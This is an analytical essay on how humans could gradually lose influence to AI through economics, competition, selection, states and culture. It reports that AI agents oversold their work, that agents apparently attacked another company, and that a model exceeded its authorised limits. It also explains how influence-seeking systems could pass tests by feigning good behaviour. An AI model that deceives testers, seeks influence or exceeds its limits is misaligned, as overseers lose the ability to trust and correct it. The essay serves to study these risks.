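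If machines did the work, an owner of 1% of the world's capital would own about 1% of the machine workers, and so would also receive about 1% of what labour earns. He could build an AI manager that shared his values exactly and could run his affairs forever or copy itself. If AI systems gained political rights, those that shared his values might vote against taxing him. People who were rich shortly after the transition to machine labour could therefore stay rich for a very long time.

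The contrary view is that owners who do no thinking will lose control of what they own. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a 2015 workshop, includes as open questions what follows if owners do no intellectual work, and whether people could keep their investments while much faster minds lived through what would be ages to them. To a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, an owner's thirty-year retirement would last 30,000 years. Few institutions have lasted even 3,000 years, and most past fortunes lasted much less.

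In both views, machines will manage the wealth. The views differ on whether owners can get managers that share their goals. Christiano wrote only that owners could "probably, eventually" determine machines' values, and current training methods shape those values indirectly and with odd results. His prediction looks fairly plausible if reliable methods arrive before owners stop understanding their affairs. If the methods arrive later, the managers already in charge may have somewhat different values, and the same durability would protect their position rather than the owners'. Christiano himself thought that influence might shift to machines with alien values during the transition and then stay there. His later account of investors whose advisers mislead them describes one way this could happen.

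### A small gap in growth rates

Machines wouldn't need to take anything from people to end up with most of the wealth. Suppose that people hold 99% of it and machines control 1%. Human wealth grows by 20% a year and machine-controlled wealth by 25%. The two are equal after t years, where

(1.25 / 1.20)^t = 99,

which gives about 113 years. If machine-controlled wealth grows by 30% a year, it takes about 57.

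| Years | Machines' share at 25% growth | Machines' share at 30% growth | Human wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | The same |
| 25 | 3% | 7% | 95 times |
| 50 | 7% | 36% | 9,100 times |
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 83 million times |

No economy could grow by 20% a year for a century, but the dates depend only on the ratio between the yearly growth factors. Growth of 2% for people and 6.25% for machines would also give 113 years.

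Even if people bought shares in whatever was growing fastest and earned the same return as the machines, their wealth could still grow more slowly because they spend some of it. That spending might be perfectly sensible, since wealth is of little use to people if they never spend it. If everyone's investments returned 25% a year and people spent 4% of their wealth at the end of each year, human wealth would grow by 20% a year, while the wealth of machines that spent nothing would grow by 25%.

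This is relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment. By year 100 in the faster case, people could still pay for hospitals and holidays on a far larger scale than today, but they would have little say over how the other 97% was used.

Relative loss can turn into absolute loss when people compete for something scarce. A tenant might spend a tenth of her income on rent. Her income grows by 20% a year, like human wealth in general, but the supply of land is fixed and her rent rises in line with the world's total wealth. In the slower case, where machine wealth grows by 25% a year, rent takes 16% of her income after 100 years and all of it after about 167. A neighbour who owns her home avoids the rising rent, as long as the law still protects her title and she can pay any property tax.

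### Would good laws be enough?

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that people should care more about living under the same laws as machines than about sharing their values. He reasoned that if machines can get what they want only by trading for it, it doesn't matter much what they want. He compared preparing for a time when machines are far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner abroad may find the local customs strange and have no skills to offer, but she can live well if the locals respect her property.

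In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that capable AI systems should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue when they are wronged, because otherwise humans and AI systems each have a reason to disable the other first. Suppose that leaving each other alone is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other side does.

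Trade can change this. If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 5 to each, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Conflict remains possible if each expects the other to attack. Trade also requires promises that both sides can rely on, and a person who promises to pay an AI can currently break that promise without consequence. Salib and Goldstein therefore think contract rights for AIs are especially important.

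The argument is weakest in the future Hanson's wage model describes. If human labour becomes nearly worthless, trading with people might be worth only an extra 0.5 to the machines. Peace is then worth 3.5 to them, and a surprise attack is again the better option. Machines that controlled most of the wealth might not need to attack, because they could pay for lobbying or persuade voters until the law suited them. People have often rewritten property law at the expense of groups that couldn't resist.

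Hanson has a good reply, which is that machines would need property law to keep the peace among themselves. If they took people's property, each machine might fear being next. This fear protects people only if machines can't easily tell human property from their own. A rule such as "humans may not own land" would be simple to write and wouldn't threaten any machine. I think the reply is strongest if the same courts, contracts and companies serve both humans and machines for so long that separating them would be disruptive.

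Property rights for AI would also make the growth gap more likely, because machines could legally keep and reinvest what they earn. These rights might reduce the danger of absolute loss while speeding up relative loss. Many people would accept that bargain if the alternative was war, but it requires machines to keep their side long after people have lost the power to enforce it.

### Sharing the proceeds

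Several proposals would spread the gains from AI more widely. Governments could tax capital and pay everyone a basic income. They could also buy shares on the public's behalf. Alaska does this with oil money and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies should promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, before anyone knows which company will make them.

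Either a basic income or shares of her own would help the neighbour without shares in Hanson's model. A basic income gives her money that a government can cut, whereas shares give her votes in companies and something to sell. Shares therefore preserve more influence, provided that companies still do what their shareholders want. They would also give people with no wages a stake in growth before they missed out on it.

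These proposals can stop wealth from moving to machines only if they also apply to the wealth machines hold. In the growth example, a yearly tax of 4% on machine-controlled wealth would equalize the growth rates, because 1.25 × 0.96 = 1.20. If machine-controlled wealth grew by 30%, the tax would have to be nearly 8%. Such rates are possible, but somebody would have to find the wealth, value it and collect the tax every year for centuries.

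Jason Draho of the bank UBS told the Wall Street Journal that there are limits to how far workers' share of income can fall because "politics start to push back". That has usually been true in democracies, where most voters are workers. This pushback would be less reliable if governments got their revenue from AI rather than from taxes on people's work.

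## Competition and selection: why keeping humans in charge may be costly

An organisation that keeps people in charge of its AI works more slowly and pays more in wages. Human control could shrink because rivals see that human review slows them down and choose to drop it. It could also shrink without anyone choosing this, because whatever grows fastest comes to make up most of the world, whether or not people prefer it. These two arguments call for different remedies, though people often conflate them. A treaty can change what rivals choose, but it has no effect on growth that nobody chose and nobody is watching.

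### Rivals that drop review

Two insurance companies use AI to settle claims. Both employ people to check the AI's decisions, which delays each payment by two days. The table shows each company's payoff, with the first company's listed first.

| | Second company keeps review | Second company drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First company drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

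If the second company keeps review, the first gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the second company drops review, the first gets 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. So the first company does better by dropping review whatever its rival does, and the same is true for its rival. Both therefore end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both kept review. This can happen even if neither company is careless or believes that machines have better judgement than people.

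Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines how a company might gradually hand control to an AI. Staff check the AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then finds that it gets better results from vague instructions, such as to plan a new advertising campaign based on past successes. The AI needs more freedom to carry these out, so the company gives it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

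Penalties can make keeping review the better choice. If an inspector has probability q of catching a company that drops review, and fines it F, the company's expected payoff from dropping review is 4 − qF when its rival keeps review and 2 − qF when its rival doesn't. Keeping review is better in both cases if qF is more than 1. A fine of 2 is enough only if the inspector catches more than half of offenders, while a fine of 10 is enough if she catches more than one in ten.

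Rivals who expect to compete for a long time can also police each other. Each could promise to keep review until it finds that the other has stopped, and then to drop it for good. Let δ be how much a company values next month's payoff relative to this month's, and let n be the number of months before a rival discovers cheating. A cheat gets 4 a month until then and 2 a month afterwards, instead of 3 throughout. Cheating doesn't pay if

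δ^n ≥ 1/2.

When δ is 0.9, the promise holds if rivals discover cheating within six months, but when δ is below 0.5, it fails even if they discover it within one. Companies have a low δ when they are in a race that one of them might soon win permanently, because the race may end before a rival can punish cheating.

The table also assumes that review costs a company more than it saves. An insurer that refuses valid claims will face lawsuits, and if mistakes cost it more than 1, it should keep its reviewers even without a treaty or fine. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, compares AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which are also risky, and argues that ruthless competition need not produce dangerous machines. Passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash because they can see a crash and know whose plane it was, but a slow loss of human control is hard to see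 and mostly harms people outside the company.

Some losses are hard to notice even for the company that suffers them. Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, defines autonomy as roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn against you. In his example of free trade, American companies saved money by manufacturing abroad, until most US military supply chains depended on Chinese production. The savings were easy to count, but the lost autonomy would matter only in a conflict. One reply is that countries that depend on each other are less likely to fight, but Ngo answers that the United States relies on China for industry and arms more than China relies on it. Ngo doesn't apply the idea to AI himself, but the insurer's case is similar. The insurer saves wages every month by dismissing its reviewers, but it doesn't discover that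 nobody remembers how to settle a claim until it needs to switch the AI off.

### Growth that nobody chooses

The argument from selection doesn't require anyone to prefer less human control. Hendrycks takes its three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must differ (*variation*), later members must resemble earlier ones (*retention*), and some kinds must spread faster than others (*differential fitness*). None of these conditions involves genes, so they could apply to web browsers, and Hendrycks thinks they will apply to AI.

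He gives the example of two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in daily work that removing it would cause chaos. In a hypothetical country, 10% of the AI systems in offices are entrenched like the second one. Each year managers scrap 30% of the easily removed systems and 10% of the entrenched ones, and replace them with copies of the remaining systems. The entrenched share rises to 12.5% after a year and passes half in the ninth year, although no manager wanted hard-to-remove systems.

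The Price equation, on which Hendrycks relies, describes any change of this kind:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is 1 for an entrenched system and 0 for any other, so its average z̄ is the entrenched share. The number of copies a system has a year later is w, and its average is w̄. The first term measures whether entrenched systems spread faster than others, and it adds 2.5 percentage points in the first year. The second term measures how systems change as people copy them. If developers redesign one in five of the entrenched systems each year so that managers can remove them easily, the second term subtracts 2.5 points, which cancels the effect of selection and keeps the share at 10%.

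AI systems clearly vary in behavior because companies adapt them to different work. Hendrycks expects some users to loosen the systems' rules as well, for instance by replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". It is less clear how much the systems' preferences vary. A few developers make the leading models, and Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences are becoming more similar, which leaves less variation for selection to act on.

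Retention is easy for software, which people can copy exactly. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse data and designs that worked before. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions that some systems now pass on their own improvements, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI developers borrow ideas from their rivals and replace whole designs at once, whereas natural selection builds up adaptations through small changes within separate family lines. These differences make it harder to predict from biology how AI will develop, but borrowing still spreads the ideas that work.

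Firms have always differed and grown at different rates, but the traits that make a firm succeed have been hard to copy. A restaurant that opens a second branch can't put the same chef in both kitchens, and much of what made the first branch succeed may not carry over. A firm run by software could put copies of the same manager in a hundred branches. If such firms become common, selection among them could be much stronger than it has ever been among human firms.

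Whether the outcome is bad depends on which traits spread. Hendrycks expects useful AI systems to spread, but also systems that only seem useful, that are hard to remove, or that gather resources. He also expects systems with weaker constraints to outcompete those with stronger ones. An AI willing to break the law has options its law-abiding rivals lack, even if it rarely uses them.

Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, but he defines selfishness by its effects, so an AI can be selfish without intending to be. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls an AI's behavior selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder for humans to interpret. Hendrycks says the same of an AI that takes over someone's job. Selfish AI in this sense will almost certainly spread, but the definition would also cover washing machines, which took over people's work and became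 widespread. The alarming conclusion, that AI systems will pursue their own ends against people, needs more evidence than the spread of automation.

### Breeders and strays

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions, but dogs meet them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that bites people may not live long enough to breed. They think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce. So far people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw.

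They judge whether an AI is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. An AI that copied itself without human supervision would have "gone feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that feral systems competing for money and computing power would be very dangerous. They also warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because breeders have produced fighting dogs and armies will want an AI equivalent. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says that selection is at least a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He finds it strange that the Darwinian argument gets less attention than the argument that any intelligent system will want to preserve itself, which rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motives are connected.

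The comparison with dogs is reassuring only if the breeder can see what she is selecting. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can watch a dog for years without the dog knowing what she is selecting for, but developers judge an AI by test scores and users' ratings, which the AI may know a good deal about.

Lo and Zhao modelled what happens when deliberate selection uses the wrong measure. In their model, each member of a population picks one of two actions. The first succeeds for everyone who picked it with probability p and otherwise the second does, and those who picked wrongly leave no offspring. The population grows fastest if a share p of its members picks the first action. If a share f does so instead, the growth it loses in each generation is

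p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If p is 0.9 and f starts at 0.5, the loss is 0.37. Suppose agents then generate variants of themselves and keep the best, but the evaluator that judges them wrongly treats 0.6 as ideal. Their f moves to 0.6, where no variant can score higher, but the true loss is still 0.23. Testing more variants gets them there sooner without reducing the error. In this model, intelligent search goes wrong, while natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on real results. But natural selection favours whatever behaviour helps the population grow, which is good for people only as long as growth depends on serving them.

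### Systems that want influence

Boudry and Friederich argue that even if AI systems could hide their motives from their developers, deception couldn't explain how selfishness began, because a system has a reason to hide selfish aims only if it already has some. They also argue that selection could build up selfishness gradually only if each generation became slightly more selfish without its developers noticing and reacting.

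The second part of *What failure looks like* suggests that influence-seeking could also arise by chance within a single round of training. Training tries out an enormous number of *policies*, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that score well. Once some policies can model the world well enough to plan, a few may happen to seek influence. Training would then keep these policies because they will score well, since good performance is how an AI gets people to use and trust it.

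Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Influence is useful for many different goals, while developers intend a specific one, so there may be many more influence-seeking policies than obedient ones. But training improves a policy in small steps, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is clever enough to seek influence successfully, and then keep refining it. He finds this only partly comforting, because when a clever system still has a slightly wrong idea of its goal, making it seek influence a little more could raise its score as much as correcting the idea would.

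Testing for good behaviour can increase the share of systems that seek influence if those systems are better at appearing well behaved. Suppose that 10% of the candidate systems seek influence and that testers look for a helpful and agreeable manner. Every influence-seeker takes care to show this manner and passes, while half of the straightforward systems fail because they are blunt or clumsy. Influence-seekers then make up 18% of the systems that pass, and 31% after a second test of the same sort. A test works much better if influence-seekers don't recognise it as one. If half of them fail such a test and 90% of the straightforward systems pass, the share of influence-seekers falls from 10% to about 6%.

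The evidence for this part of the argument is thin. The Claude models that oversold their work to the Redwood Research essayist apparently did so to look successful, and he didn't think they had coherent hidden goals. But while people are in charge, a model trying to look successful would behave much like one trying to gain influence, so good conduct in ordinary use can't rule out either motive. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to be useful and look harmless until a crisis, such as a wave of linked failures in automated systems, gives them a reason to stop.

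### An economy that runs on without people

People could also lose influence even if no single AI system sought it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that automate their management and then their engineering. The automated companies find it quicker to deal with each other, so one mines ore for another, which builds machines for a third. People welcome the cheap goods at first. Eventually, no board of directors can tell whether this trade still benefits anyone, and it slowly uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

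Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues no matter which companies take part. If a conscientious mining firm withdraws, a less conscientious one gets its customers. Fixing one company therefore does little good, just as one insurer can't preserve human review by keeping its own reviewers. But the story also depends on owners, customers and governments all failing to stop the process for many years. Owners with honest AI advisers might ask about the drinking water long before it ran out.

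Moravec thought something similar had happened near the beginning of life. *Mind Children* draws on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things to evolve were clay crystals, which passed on the pattern of flaws in their structure. Some crystals used carbon compounds, which improved the crystals' chances of being copied. In time the carbon compounds could copy themselves, and life no longer needed the clay. Moravec expected machines to replace DNA in the same way, after starting out as its helpers.

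No one has shown that life began in clay, but the hypothesis illustrates what such a takeover requires. The helper must be useful to its host, and it must acquire a way of reproducing that doesn't depend on the host. AI is already useful, but people still build the chip factories, power stations and data centres that any new copy of an AI needs. Unlike clay, people can also foresee a takeover.

### Copying whatever works

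The main argument against all of this is that people could use the same methods as their rivals. If an AI with alien values can get rich by investing patiently, people with capable and obedient AI systems can do the same, so human wealth need never grow more slowly than machine wealth. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, makes the general claim that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can put to any purpose later.

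The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI. If people hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%, people can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and each using them as well as it does. Neither the AI nor any group has an advantage, so on average people should end up with 99% of the influence.

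People could stop checking every decision themselves and still keep control, provided that an AI that wants what they want does the checking. This depends on whether such an AI is available and as capable as its rivals. The comment *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* observes that developers can more easily build AI to pursue goals that are easy to check. People can also build institutions and cooperate more easily around simple goals. Some human aims require living people to decide what to spend resources on, so people must protect their own lives and sanity, which a machine with a fixed goal needn't do.

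Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, raised another difficulty in the comments on the post. Christiano wants AI systems to respect their users' wishes, but users make mistakes, and they may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to adopt it. An AI that defers to those mistakes will lose to one that serves no user. Christiano answered that the user needn't choose the strategy. Instead of telling her AI to do something specific, such as start a car company, she can tell it to acquire flexible influence and keep her in control of it. Dai replied that Christiano seemed to have narrow wishes in mind when arguing that such an AI would be safe, and much broader ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said that the narrow wishes applied to training methods, and that the finished system should act on what users would want after reflection. It remains unclear how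 an AI could learn this reliably. Christiano conceded that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Taylor's reasoning also assumes that one side's loss is always the other's gain. The comment *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* gives a counterexample in a game between two players, here called the people and the machine. Each side values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. The people value the machine's victory at 2, because at least civilisation survives, while the machine values the people's victory at 0.

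The people move first, and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives them a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both sides. If they pass, the machine gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. Each side values its own victory at 3 and ruin at 0. The people value the machine's victory at 2, while the machine values theirs at 0. If the people pass, the machine will press the button, because it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing. The people then expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, compared with 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering. They surrender, even though they move first and have the same options as the machine. They could copy its strategy, but they care too much about avoiding ruin to want to. If they valued the machine's victory at less than 1.8, they would press the button instead.

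### Restraint in 2026

In the review game, restraint lasts if rivals can detect a breach and the firm that commits it loses more than it gains. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It acted like an insurer in the game that expects to get 1 while its rival gets 4.

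Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for collective restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, which a company can carry out alone, and ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, six companies, including Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

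OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after finding that its agents had probably attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Both decisions were costly, and OpenAI made them without waiting for its rivals. Two days after news of the shelved release, Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's decisions are good evidence that a company will hold back when its own systems cause trouble, but much weaker evidence that companies will hold back for one another's sake.

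Evaluators and auditors would raise q, the chance of catching a breach. The accord sets no fine, so the penalty F is whatever customers, investors and voters impose. Governments could set a larger penalty, but they also compete with each other. In late September the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but it doesn't let either government inspect the other's laboratories.

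## States and culture that no longer depend on people

Governments look after people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that economies and cultures also serve people partly because they depend on human work, and that governments, economies and cultures will all serve people less well as AI takes over that work.

The argument has six steps. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will keep doing so. They serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, both influences weaken. Where the systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system spreads to the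 others. If enough of them move away from serving people at once, people end up unable to direct resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

### Why institutions serve people

A government may build schools because voters demand them. A dictator may build them too, because his factories need workers who can read. The voters are steering their government on purpose, while the dictator's schools are an example of *implicit alignment*, the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they need people in order to function. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this kind of investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

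Implicit alignment also limits how badly a system can treat people. A government that starved all its farmers would soon run out of food. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this protection because they have never seen it missing, which also makes it hard to test.

A reader commenting on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up post by Kulveit, objected that rich countries already support many people whose work nobody needs. Another reader answered that people who take part in the economy care about those who don't. A pensioner is safe partly because her daughter works, votes and pays taxes. If nobody needed the daughter's work either, the daughter would have less power to protect her mother.

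Being needed has often done people little good. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved and gave them almost nothing. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what they provide and can't easily be forced or replaced. The implicit alignment that comes from needing people is therefore a weak guarantee that those in power will treat them well, and a somewhat better guarantee that they will keep enough people alive and able to work.

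### What citizens give the state

Taxes are citizens' simplest source of leverage over a government. Suppose a government is considering a ban on trade unions and independent newspapers. The ban would be worth 5% of government revenue to the people in power, but citizens would produce a fifth less and so pay a fifth less tax. If citizens supply 90% of revenue, the ban costs 18% of it and the rulers are worse off. If AI companies pay most of the tax and citizens supply only 10%, the ban costs 2% and the rulers gain. The rulers gain whenever citizens supply less than 25%. In 2024, income and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so a fall below 25% would be a very large change.

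Soldiers and police restrain a government because it must avoid enraging the families they come from and because they may refuse orders. In Moscow in August 1991, the leaders of a coup ordered commandos to storm the Russian parliament, but the commandos refused and the coup collapsed. An army of machines would have no families among the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government predict a protest and stop it before it began. Human police don't always restrain a government, though. A reader of *Shell games and flinches* recalled that mass protests in Belarus didn't sway its rulers.

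Developers could train AI soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, and such soldiers might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. But whoever controls the training decides which orders count as unlawful, and could change that definition for the whole army at once.

Officials matter because they apply rules with some judgement. A clerk who sees that a demand for money makes no sense can set it aside, but Australia's Robodebt software could not. Software still appeals to rulers because it takes no bribes, builds no rival faction and has no conscience. Citizens might welcome it too. Kulveit and colleagues expect an automated state to look successful at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, while laws become too complicated for anyone to deal with without an AI.

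### States that live on oil

No country has automated its workforce, but some governments have relied for decades on income that takes few workers to produce. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most of them sell oil. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, we should expect these governments to be less accountable to their citizens than others are.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, controlling for factors such as income and religion. For each extra percentage point of national income that came from fuel exports, a country tended to score about 0.035 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. For a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria was in 1995, the difference is about 1.5 points. According to Developing World Politics' *The Paradox of Plenty and Democracy* (2012), Ross also found the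 effect outside the Middle East, especially in poor countries, and found a similar effect for other minerals.

He considered three explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on internal security, and their people may never move into the factory and office jobs that make it easier to organise. AI could plausibly have all three effects.

The correlation doesn't prove that oil is to blame. Suppose a country earns $10 billion from oil and $30 billion from everything else, so oil makes up 25% of its income. If a dictator ruins its farms and factories and the $30 billion shrinks to $10 billion, oil's share rises to 50% even though the country produces no more oil. In this case, dictatorship has caused the dependence on oil. Weak courts might also leave a country both poor in other industries and badly governed, whether or not it had oil.

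To deal with such problems, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time. It found no sign that countries became less democratic as they came to depend more on resources, and some of its results suggested the opposite. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012) revisited the analysis and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, and afterwards many governments seized control of it. If that is right, the effect depends on who receives the money. AI profits that stayed with private companies would not free a government from depending on its taxpayers, although they might give the companies influence over the government.

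Latin America is an exception to the link between oil and dictatorship. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that oil can pay for schools and pensions, so the rich have less reason to fear that poor voters will tax them. Revenue from AI might reduce that fear in the same way.

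*Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names Norway and Botswana as countries that have done well out of their resources. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil, still taxes its citizens heavily, and saves much of its oil income in a public fund. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, shortly before prospectors found its diamonds, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout. Both countries had elections before they had resource income, which is encouraging for established democracies because they would face AI with their institutions already in place.

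The comparison with oil states is also limited because these states still need human soldiers, officials, doctors and engineers, and AI might replace all of them. In Qatar, close to nine tenths of residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have few political rights. The citizens live well even though the economy could manage without most of their labour, so people can prosper without being needed as workers. But the rulers still depend on citizens for loyalty and for trusted officials, and it is hard to say how they would behave if they didn't. The effect of 1.5 points out of ten comes from states that still needed their people in many ways. It supports the direction of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but can't show how far a state would go if it no longer needed its people at all.

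### Ideas without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat a culture as a population of ideas, habits and values that compete to spread. Some spread because they are useful, like a good recipe for bread. Others spread at people's expense, like a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who throws it away. Both kinds have needed living people to remember them and pass them on, and a community that adopts ruinous ideas tends to lose out to its neighbours. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members gave up sex, could grow only through converts and adoption, and have dwindled from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful. This dependence on people has only loosely limited harmful ideas, since ideologies have caused millions of deaths before losing support.

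AI could loosen culture's dependence on people much further. A creed that killed or sterilised its human followers could survive if AI systems kept writing its sermons, reading them and recommending them to one another. AI could also test far more versions of an idea than people can, and keep whichever held attention best, before anyone had learned to resist it.

Kulveit and colleagues give Sydney as an example of an idea that spreads through machines. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar personality in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, and companies now train their products not to behave like that, so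 people were still selecting which AI personalities persisted.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the paper, objects that people would remain the audience for culture. If they keep most of the wealth, AI will produce what they want to pay for. People harmed by a bad idea would visibly do worse, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes demand. He pointed to anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks about politics.

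Another participant in that discussion doubted that quantity alone would be decisive. If pro-human groups paid for 1% of AI-made content and others paid for 99%, the best pro-human work might still be about as engaging as the best of the rest. A simple calculation supports this. If the quality of essays follows a bell curve, the best of 99 million is only about a sixth further above average than the best of one million. The larger side would still have an advantage if people were swayed by how often they saw an idea, or if that side also controlled what people saw first.

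### What experiments have found about beliefs and language

The largest experiments on persuasion suggest that selecting for influence makes AI less truthful. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it which methods to use increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

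Hause Lin and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) tested conversations with AI models about real elections. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. These are large effects for a short conversation, but the researchers paid people to take part, and outside an experiment most people can end the conversation.

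AI also affects how people write. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 Indians and Americans to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. Although nobody had asked the model for this, the Indians who received suggestions wrote in a more Western style and left out details that a reader from their own culture would have recognised.

Attachment may make influence last longer. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children had robots at home that could offer touch and warmth but not speak. Within days the children formed strong bonds, and they turned to the robots for comfort when their mothers were away.

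In the persuasion experiments, people chose what the AI should argue for, so the results show that AI can argue effectively, but not that it will favour ideas harmful to people. The study of Indian writers comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the AI system caused the shift and nobody had planned it.

### When each system relies on the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, the state and the public can spread harm as readily as help. The state could step in if the economy stops serving people, and an angry public could vote out a government that misbehaves. But tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both governments and popular attitudes.

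Redistribution is the main example of how a well-meant correction can make things worse. Suppose AI does nearly all the work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen $30,000 a year. A citizen who once paid $10,000 in tax now pays nothing. The government no longer depends on her taxes, but she depends on its payments, which it could threaten to stop. She is much better off than she would be with no income, but her security now depends on the state rather than the economy, at a time when the state needs her least.

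Other corrections also reduce one problem while worsening another. A state that protects people from manipulative AI by deciding what they may see gains power over how they judge the state. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the state, but would leave the state more exposed to whatever had changed the voters' minds.

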